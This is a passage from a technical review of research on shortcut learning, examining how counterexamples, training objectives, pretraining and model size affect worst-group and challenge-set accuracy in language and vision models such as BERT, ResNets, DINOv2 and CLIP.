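Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about epoch 10, although it stopped improving on ordinary MNLI and QQP data at around epoch 3. Their explanation is that the model learns counterexamples to the shortcut later than other examples. On MNLI, the training loss for non-entailments with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 epochs to get near zero, much longer than the average loss. Training loss can also fall because the model memorises examples, so held-out accuracy is better evidence. Accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for held-out examples in general. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also found that models given ordinary training on MNLI reach high accuracy on minority examples only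 late in training.

In a toy problem from *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), rare counterexamples slow learning but don't limit the final accuracy. The core feature always determines the label, while the shortcut agrees with the label except in a fraction ν of the examples, so a rule that uses only the shortcut has accuracy 1 − ν. A single-layer linear network can solve the problem perfectly, and the solution is easy to find in principle, but even this network tended to stay at 1 − ν for many steps before it improved. It stayed there longer when ν was smaller or when the core feature had more possible values.

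How much the extra epochs help in practice is less certain. Rajaee et al. found almost no benefit from training for 20 epochs instead of 3. On HANS, BERT-base went from 63.9% to 65.8% and RoBERTa-base from 73.3% to 73.0%, with three seeds each and standard deviations of about two or three points. Tu et al. also compare their 62.5% for BERT-base with an earlier result of 53.8% after shorter training, but the software differed too, and in Bhargava et al.'s experiments a change of program alone made a 15-point difference. The rise within Tu et al.'s own runs is stronger evidence that longer training helps. That rise may be compatible with Rajaee et al.'s result, because many training programs lower the learning rate towards zero by the planned end of a run, so a complete three-epoch run can produce a better model than the first three epochs of a twenty-epoch run.

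Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it levels off while accuracy on the challenge set is still changing. Stopping too early also distorts comparisons between model sizes, as it did with the two RoBERTa models after one epoch.

### Multi-task learning and the counterexamples in QQP

Multi-task learning trains one model on several datasets at once. Tu and colleagues gave each dataset its own output layer on top of a shared pretrained model and added up the losses. To test on PAWS, they trained on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, so the model saw no PAWS examples. They then removed counterexamples from either QQP or MNLI and, as a control, removed random examples instead. The scores below are means over five runs of BERT-base.

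| Training data | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| All four datasets | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| All four, without random QQP examples | 91.3 | 44.3 |
| All four, without QQP counterexamples | 91.3 | 38.2 |
| All four, without random MNLI examples | 91.4 | 45.0 |
| All four, without MNLI counterexamples | 91.3 | 44.3 |

Removing only 228 counterexamples from QQP (247 elsewhere in the paper), about 0.06% of the dataset, lowers PAWS accuracy by 7.7 points. That is most of the 9.8 points that multi-task learning had added. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI has little more effect than removing random examples. The other datasets therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model learn more from the counterexamples in QQP itself.

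Leaving out whole datasets also suggests that counterexamples in the added data don't explain the robustness. PAWS accuracy falls by only 0.6 points without HANS, compared with 1.7 without SNLI and 3.6 without MNLI. If counterexamples were the explanation, removing HANS should have lowered accuracy the most, since half of HANS consists of them.

Tu and colleagues conclude that multi-task learning is only marginally better than ordinary fine-tuning once QQP's counterexamples are removed, but they compare its 38.2% with the 36.1% of a fine-tuned model that still had those counterexamples. A model trained on QQP alone without them might score well below 36.1%, and multi-task learning would then still help a good deal. The results show that the 228 counterexamples matter, but not that the other datasets are useless without them. Even the best score in the table is below the 50% expected from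 random guessing.

Multi-task learning helps less on HANS. It raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but slightly lowered the accuracy of both RoBERTa models. Most of BERT-base's gain was on lexical overlap cases, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. It rose by only 2.8 points on constituent cases and 0.4 on subsequence cases. The counterexample explanation predicts this, since 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are lexical overlap cases. RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT-base fits the explanation less well because it is nearly even across the three categories.

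### How many counterexamples a model needs

Tu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, especially when counterexamples are scarce, but their evidence is thin. RoBERTa-large had only a slight advantage in the removal experiment, and it has both more weights than RoBERTa-base and more pretraining than BERT, so the advantage may not come from size. On PAWS, where counterexamples are scarcest, a larger RoBERTa did not help. The experiments better support the weaker claim that a larger model may need fewer counterexamples but still needs some.

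Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models did better, which agrees with the first half of that claim, since 16 fine-tuning examples can include very few counterexamples. More training data improved the results further.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 artificial tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. For example, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly those sentences that contain the word "the". In the test sentences, the two features predicted opposite labels. The researchers also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training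 examples with counterexamples to the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues found that models with more pretraining can learn from fewer counterexamples, which is close to what Tu and colleagues propose. Using tasks with no competing feature, they confirmed that most of the models could already detect the linguistic features. The additional pretraining text mainly changed which feature a model tended to use. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of model size, because they chose model size separately for each amount of text.

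In these tasks, 0.1% is about 10 examples out of 10,000. MNLI has 727 counterexamples, but RoBERTa-base still makes many errors on HANS, so inference must be much harder to learn than the form of a verb.

Robustness may depend on the number of counterexamples rather than their percentage. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports experiments in which this was true of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. If it holds in general, adding ordinary examples to a dataset does no harm as long as the counterexamples stay. Warstadt et al. and Lovering et al. both varied the percentage in training sets of roughly fixed size, so their results can't show which of the two matters. The experiments in the post were run with heavy use of AI, and the post says at least one of its conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong.

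### Robustness without counterexamples

Models can sometimes extrapolate without counterexamples. In Warstadt and colleagues' tasks, when the training data contained none, RoBERTa-base usually relied on the linguistic feature if the surface feature was the presence of "the", but seldom if it was capitalisation. Lovering and colleagues likewise found that models needed no counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut.

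Fine-tuning can also reduce robustness that a model already has. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank problem that RoBERTa-large could attempt before fine-tuning. It scored 62.6% on HANS. After fine-tuning on 512 MNLI examples per label (1,536 in total), its MNLI accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3%, but its HANS accuracy fell to 54.8%. At MNLI's usual rate, a sample of that size would contain about three strict counterexamples. Fine-tuning on QQP also lowered the model's score on PAWS, from 51.8 to 29.6.

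Utama and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values. The model now scored 60.2% on HANS and still reached 82.7% on MNLI. The penalty added no counterexamples, so at least some of the model's ability to resist the shortcut must come from pretraining. Similarly, Rajaee and colleagues found that BERT showed no preference for either label before fine-tuning but began to favour entailment after a few examples. Counterexamples may still be needed for high accuracy, since 60.2% on HANS is only ten points above chance.

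Training on one kind of counterexample can also help a classifier with another kind. The Redwood post considers a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose, which learns to recognise the language instead of code. One can add Spanish prose, labelled as prose, to the training data and test the classifier on English code, which it has not seen. Across 663 pairs of features, adding one kind of counterexample was enough for the classifier to handle the unseen kind in 69% of cases. It failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the core feature.

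Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) went further in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* and tested whether training on some shortcuts helps with others. They collected 124 kinds of misleading cue in questions about images, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that leads a model to answer "rainy". Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, got 35.2% right on the held-out kinds, which is below random guessing. Fine-tuning on synthetic images of the other kinds raised this to 78.4%.

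This is extrapolation in a sense that Tu and colleagues rule out, but the model lost about 14 points on ordinary questions. The obvious answer is wrong in all the fine-tuning images, so the model may have partly learned to avoid obvious answers. Size made no consistent difference before fine-tuning. On the 124 original questions, Llama 3.2 scored 37.9% with 11 billion weights and 31.5% with 90 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 33.9% with 7 billion and 37.9% with 32 billion.

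### Using counterexamples better or using a larger model

If a shortage of counterexamples limits robustness, a training method that makes more of them should help more than adding weights. Korakakis and colleagues tested such a method, InterpoLL. It first trains a very small BERT on the task, then treats the examples this model gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples. When the main model trains on a majority example, InterpoLL mixes that example's internal vector with the vector of a minority example that has the same label, which contributes at most half of the mix. This weakens the shortcut in the majority examples, so the model has to rely more on features that both kinds share.

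| Model | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, InterpoLL | PAWS, ordinary training | PAWS, InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110M) | 62.4 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| BERT-large (340M) | 73.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 59.4 |
| T5-large (770M) | 77.8 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| T5-3B (3B) | 78.9 | 84.5 | 51.2 | 65.1 |

With ordinary training, T5-3B scores about one point higher than T5-large on each challenge set and has roughly four times as many weights. InterpoLL adds 5 points on HANS and 14 on PAWS to T5-large without making it bigger. On PAWS, BERT-base trained with InterpoLL beats T5-3B with ordinary training, which has more than 25 times as many weights.

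Larger models still do better when the main model uses InterpoLL, and T5-3B has the best scores in the table. But going from BERT-base to BERT-large adds 11 points on HANS with ordinary training and under 3 with InterpoLL. Much of the larger BERT's gain on HANS may therefore come from using the same counterexamples better, which a smaller model can also learn to do with a change in training.

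## Worst-group error and model size under two training objectives

A larger BERT seems to make better use of the counterexamples in its training data. In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers trained with extra weight on the counterexamples. Small models learned a rule that also worked on new counterexamples, while large ones mostly memorised those in the training data. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) then reported that increasing model size did no harm under ordinary training and sometimes helped. Both papers measure worst-group error on CelebA and Waterbirds, so their results probably differ because the researchers trained the models differently and enlarged different aspects of them.

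### Wider models under reweighted training

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet10, an image classifier with 10 layers, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a simpler model, a logistic regression that predicted the type of bird from between 1 and 10,000 "random features". To compute these features, they ran each picture through a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then multiplied the resulting vector by a random matrix and set the negative values to zero. Adding random features gives the regression more ways to fit the training set but no new information about the pictures.

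The smallest ResNet10 was too small to fit its training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on training images and 25.6% on test images. As the network grew wider, training error fell to zero and average test error also fell, but worst-group test error rose to over 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. Among models with enough features to fit every training example, the lowest was 42.4%.

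The large models did worst on blond men and on waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset. They had labelled every training picture in those groups correctly, so they must have learned to do so in a way that fails on new pictures. A large model could reach zero training error and a good worst-group error by using the small model's rule and memorising the few examples that rule gets wrong, but training evidently doesn't produce this solution.

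### Why a large model may memorise the counterexamples

A small model can't memorise much. If it relies on the shortcut, it gets the counterexamples wrong, and reweighting increases the loss from those errors, so using the core feature gives a lower loss. A large model can bring its loss close to zero either by using the shortcut and memorising the counterexamples, or by using the core feature and memorising the examples in which that feature is hard to read. Reweighting doesn't favour either solution, because both already have almost no loss. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training then tends towards the solution that requires less memorisation.

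Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, each with 100 numbers that carry the core feature and 100 that carry the shortcut. Each number is +1 or −1 plus random noise, which has a variance of 100 for the core numbers and 1 for the shortcut numbers. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. The average of the core numbers has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on it must memorise roughly 480 examples. The average of the shortcut numbers almost always has the same sign as the shortcut, so a model that relies on it must memorise only the 300 examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label. With random features and reweighted training, as on Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while very large models levelled off at around 55%.

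Sagawa and colleagues then varied the two quantities that affect this count: the share of counterexamples and the noise in the shortcut. When half of the examples were counterexamples, a model relying on the shortcut would have had to memorise 1,500 of them, and large models did better on the worst group than any small model. When they returned to 90% agreement and added noise to the shortcut, increasing model size raised worst-group error only if the shortcut was at least as informative as the core feature. They also tried replacing the shortcut numbers with noise centred on zero, and a large model then had the lowest worst-group error, so the harm came from the shortcut rather than from overfitting in general.

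This explanation fits the simulation well but may not apply to photographs. In the simulation, the core feature is noisier than the shortcut but no harder to compute. A bird's shape is probably hard to learn because it is complex rather than noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a complex core feature could also make large models rely on the shortcut, but leave that case to future work.

### The linear argument

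Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier. Each input contains one core number, one shortcut number with very little noise, and N further numbers that are pure noise. N stands in for model size, and with N = 0 the classifier cannot memorise anything. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two training examples are nearly at right angles, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights changes that example's score and hardly affects any other.

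Memorising an example this way makes the weight vector longer. Suppose each noise vector has squared length s². Adding α times the vector to the weights changes the example's score by αs². To correct a score by an amount c, α must be c/s², which adds α²s² = c²/s² to the squared length of the weights. Because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, the increases from several memorised examples add up.

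The length of the weight vector matters because it determines which classifier logistic regression learns when it can fit the training data perfectly. With long enough training and no penalty on the weights, their direction approaches that of the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin. That vector doesn't depend on how much each example counts in the loss, so reweighted and ordinary training approach the same classifier.

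It remains to compare the shortest vector that uses only the shortcut with the shortest that uses only the core feature. For n training examples, of which n_min are counterexamples, and positive constants A, B and C,

squared length using the shortcut ≤ A + B × n_min / s²

squared length using the core feature ≥ C × n / s².

The shortcut solution has to memorize only the counterexamples, while the core solution has to memorize a constant share of the whole training set, because the core feature is noisy in every group. Memorizing more examples requires a larger weight norm. If counterexamples are rare enough, the shortcut solution therefore has the smaller norm, and training finds a classifier close to it. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features.

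Under the theorem's conditions, a large enough N gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With N = 0 and similar data, reweighted training gives an error of less than a quarter. These conditions are extreme. At most one training example in 2,001 may be a counterexample, and there must be at least 100 counterexamples, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. In Waterbirds, one example in 20 is a counterexample. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism can occur, but the case for it at realistic proportions depends on the simulations.

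### Subsampling and regularisation

By this argument, subsampling should help, even though it discards training data. It deletes examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest one, then trains as usual on the rest. Half of the remaining examples are counterexamples, so a model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise a far larger share of the training set. Reweighting also balances the groups, but a large model's final solution depends on which examples are in the training set and hardly at all on their weights.

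On CelebA, subsampling keeps only 3.4% of the data. A large ResNet10 trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, and both had an average error of about 11%. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group error on both CelebA and Waterbirds. Subsampling requires knowing each example's group, though, and it raises average error, which is only 4.6% with ordinary training on all of CelebA.

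*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that subsampling and similar methods match more elaborate ones on CelebA, Waterbirds and two language datasets. The benefit comes from balancing the data, not from using less of it. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small random subsets of Waterbirds, which keep the full dataset's group proportions. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Selecting examples by difficulty, without group labels, produced some subsets with weaker shortcuts, but training on them did not reliably make the model more robust.

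A second remedy keeps all the data but stops the large model from fitting it perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, and the worst-group error of large reweighted models fell well below its earlier level, though average error rose somewhat. With the penalty, larger size seemed to help on Waterbirds, but a small model still had the best worst-group error on CelebA. Much of the damage therefore depends on training the model until it has fitted every example, and the number of parameters is not harmful in itself.

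### Depth and width under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues studied the case where the groups are unknown, which rules out both reweighting and subsampling. They used ordinary training throughout and varied depth and width in separate experiments. For depth, they compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, and four versions of VGG, an older image classifier. For width, they compared ResNet18 at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its normal width, and also varied the width of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. They also used the BERT models of many depths and widths that Turc and colleagues released. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from pretrained weights, all until training accuracy was close to 100%.

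The experiments used the usual CelebA task and a new one in which the label is lipstick and the shortcut is earrings. The BERT experiments used MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut instead of word overlap. Words such as "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis usually indicate a contradiction, so the worst group consists of hypotheses that contain such a word but follow from the premise.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | Both CelebA tasks | MNLI |
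|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, deeper or wider | improves | about the same | improves |
| From scratch, deeper or wider | about the same | about the same | about the same |

The largest improvement Pham and colleagues describe is for pretrained ResNets on Waterbirds, where going from 18 to 152 layers lowered worst-group error "by approximately 18.39%". They do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. If it is relative, a starting error of 60% would fall by only about 11 percentage points.

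The experiments with pretrained models can't show that depth itself helps. A deeper ResNet also learns better features from ImageNet, and the 101- and 152-layer versions use a different building block from the 18- and 34-layer ones, with four times as many output features. Training from scratch removes the pretraining difference, and depth had no visible effect in that case. This is some evidence against a general rule that extra layers increase reliance on shortcuts, though synthetic data will give a different result. The evidence is not strong, because Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. If no network can learn bird shapes well from so few images, a deeper one has little chance to do better or worse.

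Model size also mattered less than the training objective. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds with ordinary training, and compare it with 84.6% from earlier work by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, who used group labels to minimise the worst group's loss directly. The two figures come from different experiments, but the 45-point difference is far larger than the gain from any change in model size.

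### Why the two results are compatible

Sagawa and colleagues had also tried ordinary training, and their own results largely settle the disagreement. The table gives worst-group test error.

| Dataset | Training | Small model | Model that fits all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Reweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | over 50% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
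| Waterbirds | Ordinary | about 44% | about 44% |

Ordinary training gives a poor worst-group error at every size. A small model can't memorise the counterexamples, but they are so rare that it can get them wrong and still have a low average loss. Reweighting gives them more influence on the loss, which reduces a small model's worst-group error, but this effect disappears as the model grows. Large models have roughly the same worst-group error under both objectives, as expected from the linear argument. Greater size therefore hurts under reweighting because the benefit of reweighting is lost, but not under ordinary training, which never had that benefit.

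This explains the flat results but not the improvement in pretrained models, which probably comes from what each paper enlarged. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the extra random features all come from the same fixed ResNet-18, so they add only capacity to memorise. Replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 also changes how well the network can detect a bird. Under the memorisation argument, better features leave fewer examples in which the core feature is hard to detect, so a model that relies on that feature has less to memorise. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

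### A regression theory of ordinary training

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) mathematically analyze ordinary training in very wide models. Each input has two correlated parts, such as a boat and the blue background behind it, and the label depends only on the boat. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they keep the background and replace the boat with something unrelated, such as a truck. They compute the covariance between the model's output on this new picture and the original picture's label. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

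Plain linear regression passes this test when the true relationship is linear and there are more training examples than input features. The correct weights for the background are zero, and the regression recovers them apart from random error. Ridge regression fails this test because it adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. If two features always had the same value, a weight of ½ on each would predict as well as a weight of 1 on one of them, with half the squared length. The penalty therefore moves some weight from a core feature to a shortcut correlated with it. Reliance on the shortcut rises with the penalty at first, then returns to zero as a very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs towards zero.

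A model with many random features turns out to behave like ridge regression even if nobody adds a penalty. For n training examples, 2d inputs and p random features, with p much larger than n, its predictions approach those of a linear regression with the penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p) × (λ/μ₁²).

Here λ is the penalty the researcher chose, and μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that the model applies to each random feature. If λ is zero, the second term disappears but the first remains, so the model still learns the shortcut. The first term doesn't contain p, so once the model is wide enough, making it wider doesn't change the strength of the shortcut. This fits the flat results under ordinary training.

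In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a common nonlinear function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the shortcut. With an almost linear function, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer neural networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. These networks relied on the shortcut even with almost no penalty.

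The theory covers only part of what Pham and colleagues tested. It assumes random features that stay fixed during training, does not cover depth or models too small to fit the data, and analyses a covariance rather than worst-group error. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a different regression problem, with one large and one small group, and concludes that overparameterisation generally improves or stabilises results for the small group. Whether model size helps or has no effect depends on the data each theory assumes, but neither theory predicts the harm seen with reweighting.

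Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut is still rising. Tuning for ordinary accuracy can therefore favour the shortcut. Consistent with this, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports an experimental comparison in which networks tuned for ordinary accuracy did badly on minority groups, especially when the shortcut was as simple as the brightness of the background or a watermark.

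### Balancing labels without knowing the groups

Class balancing, a compromise between the two objectives, gives each label equal influence on training and requires no knowledge of the shortcut. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested it while fine-tuning six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image classifier, and five sizes of BERT. These pretrained models had 3.4 million to 101 million weights.

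Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a balancing method that suited the dataset. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted their training data completely and up to 40 points among those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse. The drop was largest on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which models can use mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

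Which method suits a dataset depends on whether its counterexamples have the rarer or the more common label. Deleting surplus non-blond people from CelebA keeps all 1,387 blond men and makes them a larger share of the data. Deleting surplus landbirds from Waterbirds also removes most of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy falls. Another method keeps all the data but shows pictures with the rarer label more often. On CelebA this worked early in training and then failed badly, which LaBonte and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the few blond men. Evidently, a pretrained network can memorise counterexamples too if it is trained on them often enough.

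LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, balancing the labels made size much more beneficial. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size and left the trend unchanged. Pham and colleagues may therefore have underestimated what a larger pretrained model can do. (LaBonte and colleagues describe the harm from width in the 2020 paper as a result of ordinary training, but those models had reweighted training.)

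### Larger pretrained vision transformers

Newer models extend the comparison to over a billion weights. *A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested four sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels, by freezing its weights and training only a logistic regression on its output. This resembles the Waterbirds experiment with random features, except that a larger DINOv2 provides new features, not just more combinations of the same ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus worst-group error.

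| Model | Weights | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, balanced groups | Cats and dogs, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 72.7 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 84.0 | 94.0 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L | 300M | 89.3 | 97.1 | 79.2 |
| ViT-G | 1.1B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 76.8 |

With ordinary training, the largest model is 20 points better than the smallest on Waterbirds. Training the logistic regression on equal numbers from each group reduces that gap to 6 points and brings ViT-S almost to the level that ViT-G reaches with ordinary training. As with BERT on HANS, making better use of the counterexamples gives part of the same improvement as using a larger model.

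In the cats-and-dogs task, every training picture shows a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and the test pictures reverse this. Even without counterexamples in training, worst-group accuracy rises by more than 20 points between ViT-S and ViT-L. Tu and colleagues, by contrast, found that most language models fell to about chance on HANS when the counterexamples were removed from training. A frozen vision model may do better because it learned to separate animals from their surroundings in pretraining, and fine-tuning can't undo that.

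One disadvantage of larger vision transformers is that they tend to direct less of their attention to the labelled object. A vision transformer's attention map shows which parts of the picture contribute most to its output. On ImageNet, 74.5% of the attention in the last layer of ViT-S fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 67.6% for the larger ViT-G. Rammohan and colleagues found the same tendency in four other families of models pretrained without labels. In DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the share on Waterbirds fell from 76.7% in the smallest model to 57.7% in one with 6.7 billion weights.

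One experiment separated the two effects of model size by using one model to choose a small crop of the picture and another to compute features from it. With ViT-S choosing the crop, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 80.4% to 94.4% as the feature model grew from ViT-S to ViT-G. Accuracy fell to 89.9% when ViT-G also chose the crop. Larger models therefore computed better features but were worse at finding the bird, and the improvement in features had the larger effect.

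The practical benefit of cropping is smaller than these figures suggest, because the birds in Waterbirds are mostly in the middle of the picture. The best combination, with two crops chosen by ViT-S, reached 95.3%, while giving ViT-G only a centre crop reached 94.9%. The four model sizes give some evidence about width but little about depth. ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 layers, and ViT-B is twice as wide, so the 11-point gain from ViT-S to ViT-B on Waterbirds with ordinary training came without extra depth. ViT-L and ViT-G are deeper as well as wider, so their further gains could come from either.

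### Vision-language models without fine-tuning

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned pictures and can then classify new pictures without further training. It compares each picture with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the closest. Because the model is not trained on CelebA, no training objective there can strengthen or weaken a shortcut, so any shortcut must come from pretraining.

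In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion weights on CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and it has two shortcuts: the city or country scene behind the car, and an object beside it, such as a traffic light or a cow. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 for worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

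Larger models in this collection often had more or better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of such models and compared every pair within each set, 26 pairs in all.

| Measure | Average change in the larger model | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.6 points | 10 of 26 |
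| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.2 points | 12 of 26 |

Larger models did worse on UrbanCars in some model sets but not in others. Between the smallest and largest model of each set, all five sets from Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families got worse, by 5 to 32 points. Of the six sets of CLIP-type models, four improved by 6 to 8 points, one stayed the same and one fell by 46. Results can also change erratically as size increases. One SigLIP 2 set fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4%. Because results vary this much, the average change of −4.2 points is a poor guide to how a larger model in another family would do.

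The wording of the descriptions also matters. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 templates instead of one, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, but it remained much weaker than on ImageNet.

On UrbanCars, larger models did better mainly on pictures where the shortcuts gave the right answer. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose scene and neighbouring object both matched the label, and 0.16 for cars where both pointed to the wrong label. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of picture therefore tended to grow with size, even though accuracy on the harder kind did not generally fall.

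*From What to How* (2025) reports a more favourable result for size. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at giving true pictures of an ImageNet class higher scores than misleading pictures that only contain something associated with it. Worst-group accuracy also requires the correct label to outscore the competing label on each picture, so a model can rank pictures of blond people well and still label most blond men non-blond.

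The amount of pretraining data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. Across the 194 models, its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars, and it held even for cars where both shortcuts were wrong. How the data is selected seems to matter too. Models trained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the filtering, but the two groups of models also differ in architecture.

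## Depth and width varied on synthetic features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained networks of different depths and widths on artificial data in which they could control a shortcut's predictivity and availability. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more. This result is a main source of the claim that depth amplifies shortcut reliance, but it seems to conflict with the findings of Pham and colleagues, who trained ResNets from scratch and saw no visible difference with depth.

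### Two features of adjustable strength

Each example begins as a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers: z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Both numbers vary around a centre with a variance of 1. The centre is yμ_s for the shortcut and yμ_c for the core feature, so a positive number suggests the label +1 and a negative number suggests −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

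ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ. A larger μ moves the two classes further apart and makes the feature more predictive. Hermann and colleagues gave the core feature a predictivity of 0.9, which requires μ_c ≈ 1.28. In the depth experiment the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, so μ_s ≈ 1.04.

Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use a feature than its predictivity alone would justify. The main experiments control it through amplification. The network receives 100 inputs, which combine the two numbers as

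x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Doubling α_s doubles the shortcut's effect on the inputs but doesn't change how often it is right. In the depth experiment, α_s was 64 times α_c. A background that fills most of a photograph is a rough equivalent.

The task differs from Waterbirds in several ways. Both features are noisy, and the core feature is only the more predictive of the two, pointing to the wrong label in 10% of examples. Counterexamples to the shortcut are common, making up 15% of the data, or about 480 of the 3,200 training examples. The 100 inputs contain only the two features, so a network can't use irrelevant noise to memorise counterexamples, which was the mechanism in the linear proof by Sagawa and colleagues.

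### Shortcut bias

The optimal classifier for this task relies partly on the shortcut, because the shortcut carries a little information that the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with this classifier, which is linear for this kind of data. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the optimal weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c ≈ 0.27 for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s ≈ 0.66 for the core feature. This classifier is right on about 90.7% of examples, less than a percentage point better than the core feature alone.

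To measure reliance, they test a trained network on n = 900 probes, which form an even grid of 30 shortcut values by 30 core values. Writing ŷ for the network's decision on a probe,

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

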